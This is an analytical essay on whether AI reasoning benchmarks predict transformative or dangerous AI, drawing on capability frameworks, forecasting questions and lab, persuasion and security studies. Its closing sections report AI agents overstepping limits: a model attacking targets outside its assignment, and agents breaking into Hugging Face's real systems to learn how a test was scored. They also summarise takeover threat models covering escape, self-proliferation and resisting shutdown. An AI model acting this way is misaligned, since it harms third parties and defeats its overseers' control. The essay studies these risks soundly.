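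GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2 are not convincing support for Fourati's measure. He points out that two versions of the model scored 10 and 18 percent, which is much closer to 24 percent than to 58. But percentages on different tests are not on a common scale. An easier set of grid puzzles could have raised GPT-5's score to 58 percent without any change in the model. The ARC Prize Foundation also designed the puzzles to be hard for the AI of the time, so low scores were to be expected.

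Whether strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another depends on the task. A system that proves theorems can do excellent work without remembering last week, so its mathematical strength makes up for its lack of long-term storage. An accounting assistant that forgets each client's instructions can't make up for it by being good at algebra, though good notes might help. A single average of any kind has to treat both cases the same way.

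Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this. In their example, a system scores 90 percent in total but zero for long-term memory storage. It would be perfect at everything else and still work like a person with amnesia. They publish the total for convenience, but recommend reporting the whole cognitive profile. Dhar and colleagues want to measure average success over many tasks, but they also warn that two systems with the same average can be very different, since one may fail only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest.

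### A profile measured against people

Google DeepMind's framework gives no total at all. Burnell and colleagues propose to test a system in three stages:

1. Give it many tasks for each of the ten faculties. The tasks should be private, vary in format and difficulty, and have been checked by an independent organization.
2. Give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large and representative sample of adults who have finished at least secondary school.
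3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of these people the system outperforms.

Seven points for reasoning and four for visual processing are not really comparable, because each score depends on how hard the testers made the tasks. Averaging the scores leaves this problem in place, but comparing the system with a human sample solves it. If the system outperforms 80 percent of people at reasoning and 30 percent at visual processing, both figures at least refer to the same people. Percentages of people can mislead too. On tasks that almost everyone does nearly perfectly, a system that makes slightly more mistakes than usual could rank below 99 percent of the sample and still be good enough for most jobs.

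Burnell and colleagues expect a system that is above the human median on all ten faculties to do well in many real-world settings. Few people would meet this requirement. If the faculties were unrelated in people, only one person in 1,024 would. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5, which is closer to what psychologists find, about one in 11 would. Burnell and colleagues also describe a system that reaches the 99th percentile on every faculty, and say that even this result would need further scrutiny before anyone drew conclusions from it.

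Burnell and colleagues profile only invented systems in their paper. Profiling real ones will be expensive, because existing benchmarks cover several faculties badly and few have a proper human sample. The researchers also want each profile to show its uncertainty, since a model can give very different answers when it repeats a task. Forecasters will still have to decide which faculties matter for the outcome they are predicting, and Burnell and colleagues do not expect a profile to settle that. They recommend also testing systems on complete pieces of real work, which they consider the better way to predict economic effects.

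## What reasoning scores say about transformative AI

Reasoning scores may be the right thing for forecasters to watch even if they are a poor guide to a system's other abilities. AI could transform the economy mainly through research, which consists largely of reasoning about unsolved problems. In that case, a system that reasons superbly but forgets instructions might matter more than one that can do an average office job from start to finish.

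### The argument from research

A human researcher needs about 25 years of upbringing and training, and can think about only one problem at a time. A company with an AI system of the same ability could run thousands of copies at once. The copies' discoveries would also benefit people who never used the system, as a better battery helps anyone who drives an electric car. Karnofsky's first condition for transformative AI describes this case, since it requires AI to replace scientists but doesn't require it to replace accountants or nurses. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) suggests that progress in mathematics alone could speed up discoveries in medicine and engineering.

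The argument is strongest for research on AI itself, because better AI could help researchers build still better AI. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes this loop with a number like the one epidemiologists use for how many people each patient infects. The number compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress becomes harder. As a simplified example, suppose researchers make a 10-point improvement, and each improvement leads to one half as large in the next generation of systems. The total is 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, which never exceeds 20. If each improvement instead leads to one 1.2 times as large, the improvements keep growing, from 10 points to 12 to 14.4 and so on.

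In this model, the change from the first case to the second need not happen at any particular level of ability. Progress can also be fast while the number is below 1, for instance because companies are buying more chips. A reasoning benchmark measures ability, so even a perfect score would not show which case applies.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a related distinction between feedback loops, which AI and most other technologies have long had, and self-sustaining acceleration, which is much rarer. Acceleration is self-sustaining only if AI can speed up its own progress without any growth in human labor or computing power. Fully automating AI research would not guarantee this, because the result also depends on how much extra progress the extra research brings.

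### Why good reasoning might change little

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will spread slowly whatever it can do in the laboratory. Companies first have to turn new methods into products, and customers then have to reorganize their work around those products. Factory owners gained little from electricity at first because they replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they rebuilt their factories around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that lawyers' work does not consist of answering bar exam questions, so a model that passes the exam may still be far from able to do a lawyer's job.

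This objection is strong for hospitals and law firms, where mistakes have serious consequences and regulators have to approve changes, but weaker for AI research. An AI company can start using its own model the day it finishes training it, without anyone's permission.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, object to the research argument more directly. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, also from 2025, they argue that research accounts for less economic growth than people tend to assume, and that much growth comes from accumulating equipment and other capital. They also think research jobs require many abilities besides abstract reasoning, such as handling equipment and coordinating with other people. They argue that by the time AI could do all of that, it could do most other jobs too, and that doing those jobs would be worth more than automating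 research.

A simple formula shows how much the other parts of research matter. If reasoning takes up a share *f* of the time a project needs, and AI does it *s* times as fast, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

Suppose reasoning takes 60 percent of a research project's time, experiments take the rest, and AI makes the reasoning ten times as fast. The project then goes about 2.2 times as fast. Even instant reasoning would make it only 2.5 times as fast, because the researchers would still have to wait for experiments. This calculation assumes that they still need the same experiments, which may be too pessimistic, because someone who reasons better can often choose a few informative experiments instead of running many.

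Because the transformation has not happened, researchers can test these arguments only indirectly, by checking whether high reasoning scores have coincided with results that should come before it, such as new discoveries and faster research.

### Open problems in mathematics

Reasoning scores should predict new discoveries best in mathematics, because a mathematician needs no laboratory, patients or customers. If systems that do very well on reasoning tests could not produce new mathematics, there would be little reason to expect them to produce new medicines.

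The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of problems that nobody has solved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, September 2026) turns 68 of them into a benchmark. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloging Erdős's problems, chose the 68 from 652 unsolved ones for their interest and difficulty. A human solution to any of them would be worth publishing in a good journal. The AI has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

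Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the first results. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra, which had scored nearly perfectly on FrontierMath Tier 4, solved 2 of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Astra's lead is unlikely to be luck, although two problems would usually be too few to establish that one model is better than another. Epoch AI made extra attempts with Astra, and including those, the model solved both problems every time, ten times in all. With larger budgets and other changes to the setup, it solved three more problems, though each took several attempts. The five solutions cost over $220,000 in total, most of it spent on failed attempts.

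The low score partly reflects the requirement to write the proof in Lean. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem earlier in 2026, its proof filled 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines because it also had to include a proof of a deep theorem that the written proof could cite. A model could therefore find a proof but run out of money while translating it into Lean.

The score also went out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by the end of October. That total includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, but many came from a single OpenAI release.

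As of October 6, OpenAI had published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says an average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a commercial product. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. If each family answered one problem, the model succeeded on about 9 percent. The real success rate could be higher, because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough, or lower, if many proofs turn out to be wrong.

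Mathematicians have checked only part of this material. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The company revised 14 others. About 42 percent of the main results have a Lean version, but Lean can check only a proof's logic, not whether the result is new or important (Techno-Science, *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, 2026). The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, only one of which was formally verified (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026).

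Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), he also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Without them, outsiders can see that the model can produce new mathematics but cannot estimate how often it will succeed on a problem they care about. Epoch AI's benchmark fixes the list of problems in advance to avoid this difficulty.

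If Sutherland is right, these results are good evidence that high reasoning scores predicted new mathematics. A forecaster who took Tier 4 scores seriously in 2025 would have been less surprised in 2026 than one who dismissed them as test-taking skill. The evidence is much weaker for the next step in the argument, that mathematical results speed up other sciences.

In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, one of seven math problems with a million-dollar prize. The problem concerns the equations for fluid flow. Engineers already use these equations every day, and a deeper understanding of them could lead to better models of turbulence and aircraft lift. But a correct answer to the prize problem does not give engineers that understanding. Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed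 the 166-page proof was correct but had learned very little from it. One thought it could help the field after serious rewriting.

A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean version does not match the written proof, so it did not settle what that proof contains (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, 2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, so the result probably stands despite the mismatch. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

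Later in October, OpenAI claimed to have disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which concerns how fast any computer program can solve certain problems. This could eventually matter outside mathematics because many practical tasks depend on such limits. OpenAI's claim about Yang-Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, shows why forecasters should wait before counting announcements. After the company's 1,147-page manuscript became public, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a post on a Columbia University-hosted blog, called the announcement a publicity stunt and rejected claims that the result solves half of the prize problem. The blog's author is a harsh critic, but the official assessments of parts of the manuscript are also incomplete.

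### Research on AI

Mathematicians usually start with a precise question and can recognize a correct answer. In AI research, the question is often less precise and a correct answer harder to recognize. OpenAI has said that GPT-5.6 Sol saved its researchers several weeks by helping to train a smaller model, but that task had a measurable goal. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested more open-ended work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave the main questions of two unpublished papers to AI agents, which are models that can take many actions by themselves. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results.

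This design prevents contamination, since the answers were not online. It also avoids relying on ordinary peer review, which is inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed about whether to accept roughly a quarter of them. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and mention only the one a conference accepts.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days to write a paper good enough for a top conference, with $3,000 for model use, further credits for experiments, and web access. Both agents did all the programming without help and proposed directions much like those the human researchers had taken. But the human researchers rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

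The agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. They abandoned their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They used less than half of their budget for the model, although the instructions encouraged them to use all of it. Over dozens of rounds, AI reviewers identified many of the faults that the human graders later found and never recommended acceptance, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats.

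These failures mostly involve planning, changing approach and judging one's own work, abilities that Burnell and colleagues place under executive functions and metacognition. A test of reasoning could easily miss them. The study therefore supports Erdil and Barnett's claim that research requires more than reasoning, even when the researcher doesn't handle equipment.

But two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Narayanan and Kapoor, who co-wrote the study, had already argued that AI would change the world slowly. Repeating one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software gave similar results, so the original software probably did not cause them. Both models now have stronger successors, and the team plans to test more papers and newer models.

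Anthropic's own records show that AI can take over much of the work of AI development without an equal gain in speed. The company reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic adopted in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. It later said that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, though it used its own models to make that judgment. Yet Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in the pace of its research.

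The formula above suggests why. If writing code takes 30 percent of a project's time and AI does it ten times as fast, the whole project goes only about 1.4 times as fast. That speedup would still matter to a company in a close race, and a test designed to detect only a doubling would miss it.

Something similar seems to have happened with software in general. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, according to a summary that MIT Sloan published in September 2026. Downloads did not rise correspondingly. Because 180 percent is the top of a range, the typical gap between coding activity and releases may be smaller. Programmers may also have used the time to improve existing products, which would not show up in a count of releases. Even so, somebody has to decide what to build, check that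 it works and persuade people to use it, and being better at writing code does not automatically speed up those steps.

### Measuring work instead of abilities

Some testers avoid choosing among faculties by measuring how well AI does complete pieces of work. METR's time horizon expresses this as a length of time. METR first has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records or estimates how long each one takes. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

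chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−*b* × log₂(*h*/*t*))).

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *b* measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the model's chance of success is 50 percent. If a model has a horizon of four hours and a *b* of 0.6, it will succeed at about 77 percent of one-hour tasks and 23 percent of 16-hour tasks. The horizon measures how long people take, so the model may finish a four-hour task in ten minutes.

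In METR's table of January 2026, GPT-4 scored 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 scored 214 minutes, though a correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. In May, METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, and few of its tasks are long enough for the best models. If a model with a *b* of 0.6 succeeds at nine out of ten eight-hour tasks, its horizon on the curve is about 100 hours. If it succeeds at eight, the horizon is about 40 hours, so a single task changes the estimate by about 60 hours. METR could fix this with longer tasks, but it would have to find people to spend weeks on each one.

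A time horizon is easier to interpret than a reasoning score because it has a unit that people understand. Long tasks also require planning and recovering from mistakes, so a system cannot do well on reasoning alone. But a tester who sees a model fail at a ten-hour task does not learn which ability it lacked. The measure also depends on whose time is used as the human baseline. METR found that outside contractors took several times as long to fix problems in software as its maintainers did. A model that matches a contractor may therefore be much less useful than an employee who has learned how the software works.

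GDPval, which Tejal Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2025, covers many more kinds of work. Professionals in 44 occupations supplied tasks from their own jobs, such as a legal brief or a nursing plan. Others in the same profession compare an AI's work with a person's without knowing which is which. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in just under half of the comparisons. OpenAI reported 83 percent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

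The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields including architecture, animation and video production. An agent succeeds on a project only if a reasonable client would accept its work in place of the freelancer's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects when the index came out in October 2025. Much stronger models have appeared since, so this figure is weak evidence of what AI can do now.

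GPT-5 performed very differently on the two tests. In the autumn of 2025, it matched or beat the professionals in about 40 percent of GDPval comparisons but completed under 2 percent of the Remote Labor Index projects. GDPval gives the model a clear assignment and usually asks for a document. Remote Labor Index projects are freelance jobs that are often longer and require several kinds of files that have to work together. Testers who choose real work over reasoning puzzles therefore still have to decide which tasks to include, and either score alone would have been a poor basis for predicting the other.

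Burnell and colleagues cite both tests as examples of how to predict economic impact. Either seems a better choice than a reasoning score because its tasks resemble what employers pay for, but neither has a long record as a predictor. A model could win most GDPval comparisons while a company still needed a person to talk to the client, work out what the assignment was and take responsibility for mistakes. Faculty tests are more useful when a developer wants to know why a system fails, or when a forecaster wants to know whether the same weakness will affect untested jobs.

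AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists OpenAI's more recent results for Astra, including 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. Even a model that solves nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4 can therefore fail at many ordinary computer tasks.

### What forecasting questions assume

After Astra's release, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought so too. AGI Society notes that neither gave a definition or a test. People who write forecasting questions do have to specify tests, because someone will later have to decide whether the event has happened. By choosing the tests, they also choose which mental abilities count.

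On the forecasting website Metaculus, a popular question asks when someone will announce the first "weakly general" AI. One system has to pass all four of these tests:

| Test | Abilities it mainly requires |
|---|---|
| Pass a text-only Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Language and social understanding |
| Score at least 90 percent on Winogrande or a similar set of questions | Language and everyday knowledge |
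| Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages | Mathematical reasoning and perception |
| Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Learning, exploration and planning |

In the Turing test, judges chat with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. The Loebner Prize was a yearly contest of this kind. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found in 2025 that judges mistook GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 percent of five-minute conversations. But the model had instructions to play a particular character, and a longer conversation with an expert judge would be harder. The test also rewards a system for hiding what it is, so a model that admits to being an AI would fail however intelligent it was.

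Winogrande tests whether a model can tell what a word refers to. In "Ana couldn't put the box on the shelf because it was too high", "it" means the shelf, but if the last word is "heavy", "it" means the box. In 2023, OpenAI reported a score of 87.5 percent for GPT-4, just below the threshold. Nobody would now expect the best models to have trouble with these questions, except where the answer key is wrong.

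GPT-4 also scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics, well above the 600 that Metaculus gives as the 75th percentile in 2016. But to prevent contamination, the Metaculus question allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, and a model trained on much of the web has probably seen more. A system that solves research problems could therefore fail to qualify because its developers didn't remove old SAT exams from its training data.

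The last test is the most different from a reasoning benchmark. *Montezuma's Revenge* is a 1984 treasure-hunt game in which the player must climb, jump and avoid a rolling skull before earning any points. Older game-playing programs learned from points, so they had almost nothing to learn from in this game. The system must work from the screen and use the standard controls. Like ARC-AGI-3, the game requires exploration, but it also requires good timing, and guides to it have been online for decades. The 100-hour limit applies to playing, not reading, so a language model could start with a detailed description of every room.

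The question also requires a single system that can, for example, explain its answer to an SAT problem or describe what it is doing in the game. This rules out four separate programs sold as one product. None of the tests requires the system to remember anything for a month or complete a long project.

In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected such a system in August 2028. They were probably not waiting for better mathematical reasoning, since GPT-4 had passed the required score three years earlier. The date probably depends more on the video game, the limit on SAT exams and whether anyone runs all four tests on one system. The forecast may therefore reflect those details more than expectations about general intelligence.

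Metaculus has a harder question about the first "general" AI. To count, a system must pass a two-hour Turing test with experts trying to expose it, score highly on academic and programming questions, and assemble a complicated model car from written instructions. Assembling the car requires control of a robot body, so a system that could do every office job but had no working hands would not count. Burnell and colleagues include this kind of control in their list of abilities, while Hendrycks and colleagues leave it out.

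The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction), defines AGI by performance in occupations. Under the definition in its June 2026 report, AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The definition doesn't name specific mental abilities, but it requires many of them indirectly. A good lawyer remembers her clients and persuades judges, and a good manager plans for next year, so a system without long-term memory or social understanding would probably fail to qualify.

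The forecasts differ by more than 20 years:

| Question | Forecasters | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus | August 2028 |
| First general AI | Metaculus | October 2032 |
| Better than top professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations | Superforecasters | 2047 |
| Better than top professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations | Experts | 2050 |

The institute's dates apply only if most of its panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gives that an 80 percent chance. Multiplying 80 percent by one half gives a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050, but only roughly, because both figures are medians of many people's answers. The definitions do not account for the whole gap, because different people answered the different questions. The institute says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating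 progress.

Even the strictest of these questions isn't about when AI will be transformative. Suppose AI could do most office jobs adequately and at low cost, but the best negotiators could still beat it. It would not be AGI by the institute's definition, because it would fall short in one occupation. But it would meet Karnofsky's second condition if those office jobs earned more than half of the world's wages in 2016. Transformative AI could therefore arrive years before the experts' date for AGI, even if their forecast is right.

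## What reasoning scores say about dangerous AI

A system can be dangerous without being generally intelligent. Besides AGI, Hendrycks and colleagues define six types of AI that they consider strategically relevant, some of which could arrive before AGI:

- **Pandemic AI** can create and produce new pathogens capable of causing a pandemic.
- **Cyberwarfare AI** can plan and carry out complex attacks on critical infrastructure, such as energy grids or financial systems.
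- **Self-sustaining AI** can keep itself running indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence.
- **Recursive AI** can do all of AI research and development without people, and so create much more advanced systems.
- **Superintelligence** greatly exceeds human thinking in almost every field.
- **Replacement AI** does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical ones.

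Pandemic AI and cyberwarfare AI each have to be very good at only one kind of work. Superintelligence has to be good at nearly everything, and replacement AI needs physical skills that AGI does not. A forecaster who uses the arrival of AGI to predict these systems could therefore expect pandemic and cyberwarfare AI too late, and superintelligence and replacement AI much too early.

A system can also be generally intelligent without being dangerous in these particular ways. Hendrycks and colleagues require AGI only to match a well-educated adult. Most well-educated adults could not engineer a pathogen or break into a bank's computers, so a system could earn a perfect score and still be unable to do either. It might not stay harmless for long, since someone could run thousands of copies and have each study virology.

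### The abilities that writers on risk name

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom named six "cognitive superpowers" that would help an AI system take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, explains that he credits a system with a superpower only if its ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilization combined, so a system that hacks slightly better than the best human team would not qualify.

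The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set a lower bar in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He was interested in systems that might seek power and end up permanently disempowering humanity, and he describes them by three properties:

- **Advanced capability** is doing better than the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy.
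- **Agentic planning** is making plans and carrying them out in pursuit of objectives, using a model of how the world works.
- **Strategic awareness** is having a model of the world that shows fairly accurately what gaining and keeping power over people would achieve.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) treats situational awareness as a precondition for existential risk from AI. A system is situationally aware if it knows that it is an AI and whether it is still in training.

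Carlsmith does not think advanced capability requires AGI. He also doubts that anyone will find a level of capability that is both necessary and sufficient for danger. He chose a low bar, knowing it would include some systems that pose little threat.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine capabilities for developers to test for because they could contribute to extreme risks. A risk counts as extreme if it could, for example, kill tens of thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The list leaves out abilities that are useful for almost anything, such as understanding text, and reasoning is not on it either.

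The table compares the three accounts. The last column gives a rough judgment about reasoning tests such as formal proofs and grid puzzles.

| Ability | Bostrom | Carlsmith | Shevlane and colleagues | Does a reasoning test measure it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into computers | Hacking | Hacking | Cyber-offense | Partly |
| Influencing people | Social manipulation | Persuasion and manipulation | Persuasion and manipulation; deception | Very little |
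| Outmaneuvering opponents | Strategizing | Business, military and political strategy | Political strategy | Partly |
| Science and weapons | Technology research | Scientific research, engineering | Weapons acquisition | Partly |
| Building better AI | Intelligence amplification | Could fall under scientific research | AI development | Partly |
| Making money | Economic productivity | Could fall under business strategy | Part of self-proliferation | Very little |
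| Carrying out long plans | Part of strategizing | Agentic planning | Long-horizon planning | Short plans only |
| Understanding its own position | Not listed | Strategic awareness | Situational awareness | No |
| Escaping and spreading | A use of hacking and social manipulation | Not listed | Self-proliferation | No |

A reasoning score is not a clear measure of any ability in the table. Finding a flaw in a program takes inference, much like finding the faulty step in a proof, but a hacker also has to know a great deal about real systems and avoid detection after breaking in. Situational awareness is mostly knowledge, such as which company trained the model and who can change it. A model could be good at either grid puzzles or situational awareness without being good at the other.

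Planning toward a goal appears in all three accounts, although only 24 percent of the experts in the 1984 survey counted goal-directedness as part of intelligence. Carlsmith explains why goals make AI more dangerous by comparing it with a nuclear meltdown. The contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not try to stop the cleanup, whereas an AI system with a goal might resist efforts to limit the harm it does. Harm from a system without goals is easier to limit because the system will not work to gain more power or resist being switched off.

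However, someone who misuses AI can supply the goal. Shevlane and colleagues point out that a user can also supply abilities the model lacks, or hire other people who have them. They expect the most dangerous cases to combine several capabilities. A model that writes excellent attack software but cannot plan beyond the next hour is not a great threat by itself, but it may become one when used by a criminal who can plan for months.

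Some critics doubt that more intelligence brings more power, even when a system has goals. Bostrom begins his chapter by claiming that slightly better brains gave humans their dominance over other animals. The computer scientist Ernest Davis replied that the much larger growth in brains before humans appeared had no such effect. Carlsmith similarly concedes that the fate of mice has never depended on chimpanzees, though chimpanzees are much more intelligent. If Davis is right, even a perfect measure of general intelligence would need a separate argument to connect it with danger.

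### A trial in a biology laboratory

By mid-2025, leading AI models were outperforming experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such models could help beginners do laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off, while the other 76 had only the internet.

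For eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus. Four people with AI (5.2 percent of that group) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks, which was the study's main measure.

This is weak evidence that AI made no difference, because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success. The group with AI also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In the cell culture task, 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without, a difference that could be due to chance.

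Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. AI may therefore have helped a fair amount or not at all, but it probably did not triple the chance of success.

The result gives forecasters in particular a reason for caution. In a companion study, subject experts and superforecasters predicted that AI would more than double the success rate, from 12 percent without it to 27 percent with it. They overestimated both rates, and strong benchmark results may have contributed to their expectation of such a large gain from AI.

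Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap between benchmarks and laboratory work. Experts write the benchmark questions and know which terms to use, while a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Laboratory work also depends on skills that are hard to put into words. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because they could watch someone do the work. Participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture.

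Better reasoning may add little to a person's chance of success. Suppose a project has five stages and a beginner has a 50 percent chance of completing each, or about a 3 percent chance of completing all five. If an AI system makes two of the stages certain, the chance of completing the project rises to 12.5 percent. If the other three stages depend on steady hands, a system that reasons ten times better will not raise that chance further.

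In the group without AI, participants who scored higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at cell culture. The association was about as strong in the group with AI, but there it could have been due to chance. A person's reasoning score can therefore help predict how well they do in a laboratory, but a model's benchmark score is much less useful for predicting how much the model will help them.

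All this applies to models that are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, since newer models make fewer mistakes and people are getting better at using them. Beginners are also only one group of possible attackers. A trained biologist can check a model's suggestions and may gain much more from using the model.

### A contest with professional persuaders

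Persuasion is on all three lists of dangerous abilities, and AI has already beaten experts at it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Oxford, the UK government's AI Security Institute and other institutions, compared six AI models with several groups of people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted about an unrelated subject instead.

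The human persuaders had good reason to try hard. The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. Some later returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The table shows how far each group shifted opinion, compared with the unrelated chat:

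| Persuader | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13 to 14, depending on the experiment |

The AI's advantage over the coached debaters does not seem to come mainly from better reasoning. The AI wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and reply speed, its advantage disappeared. Across the groups, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell which claims were false.

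Most reasoning benchmarks give no credit for speed, and Burnell and colleagues left it off their list of faculties. A forecaster worried about persuasion would have to include speed, though leaving it out may be sensible for defining intelligence.

In a further experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. The same model had scored below 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Anyone relying on that benchmark to detect dangerous abilities would have had no warning, though older reasoning tests might have given some.

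These results do not show that AI can control what a population believes. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. The participants were paid, and getting people to spend 14 minutes chatting about policy may be harder than changing their minds once they do. The danger probably depends on who controls such systems and how often people talk to them, which no test of the model's reasoning can measure.

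### Attacks that nobody requested

The most recent results in computer security fit the idea that models with better reasoning are also more dangerous. Before GPT-6 Astra was released, the AI Security Institute tested it in a simulation with OpenAI's safeguards against cyberattacks switched off. TNW reported in September 2026 that Astra completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in 6.3 percent. Astra also scored far higher than Sol on ARC-AGI-3.

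Two models are far too few to establish a connection. Astra is better than Sol at a wide range of tasks, so many other benchmarks would have put the two in the same order. The result is also hard to interpret as a measure of skill. Nobody had asked either model to make these attacks, so Sol may have completed none because it lacked the ability or because it never tried.

How dangerous an AI system is depends on what it tends to do as well as what it can do. A locksmith can open almost any front door, but few locksmiths burgle houses. Shevlane and colleagues therefore recommend testing both whether a model could cause extreme harm and whether it has worrying tendencies, such as resisting shutdown, seeking power or pursuing long-term goals that nobody gave it.

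According to a METR investigation, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026 broke into Hugging Face's real systems, apparently to learn how the test was scored. A high hacking score might have shown beforehand that the agents were capable of this, but not that they would do it.

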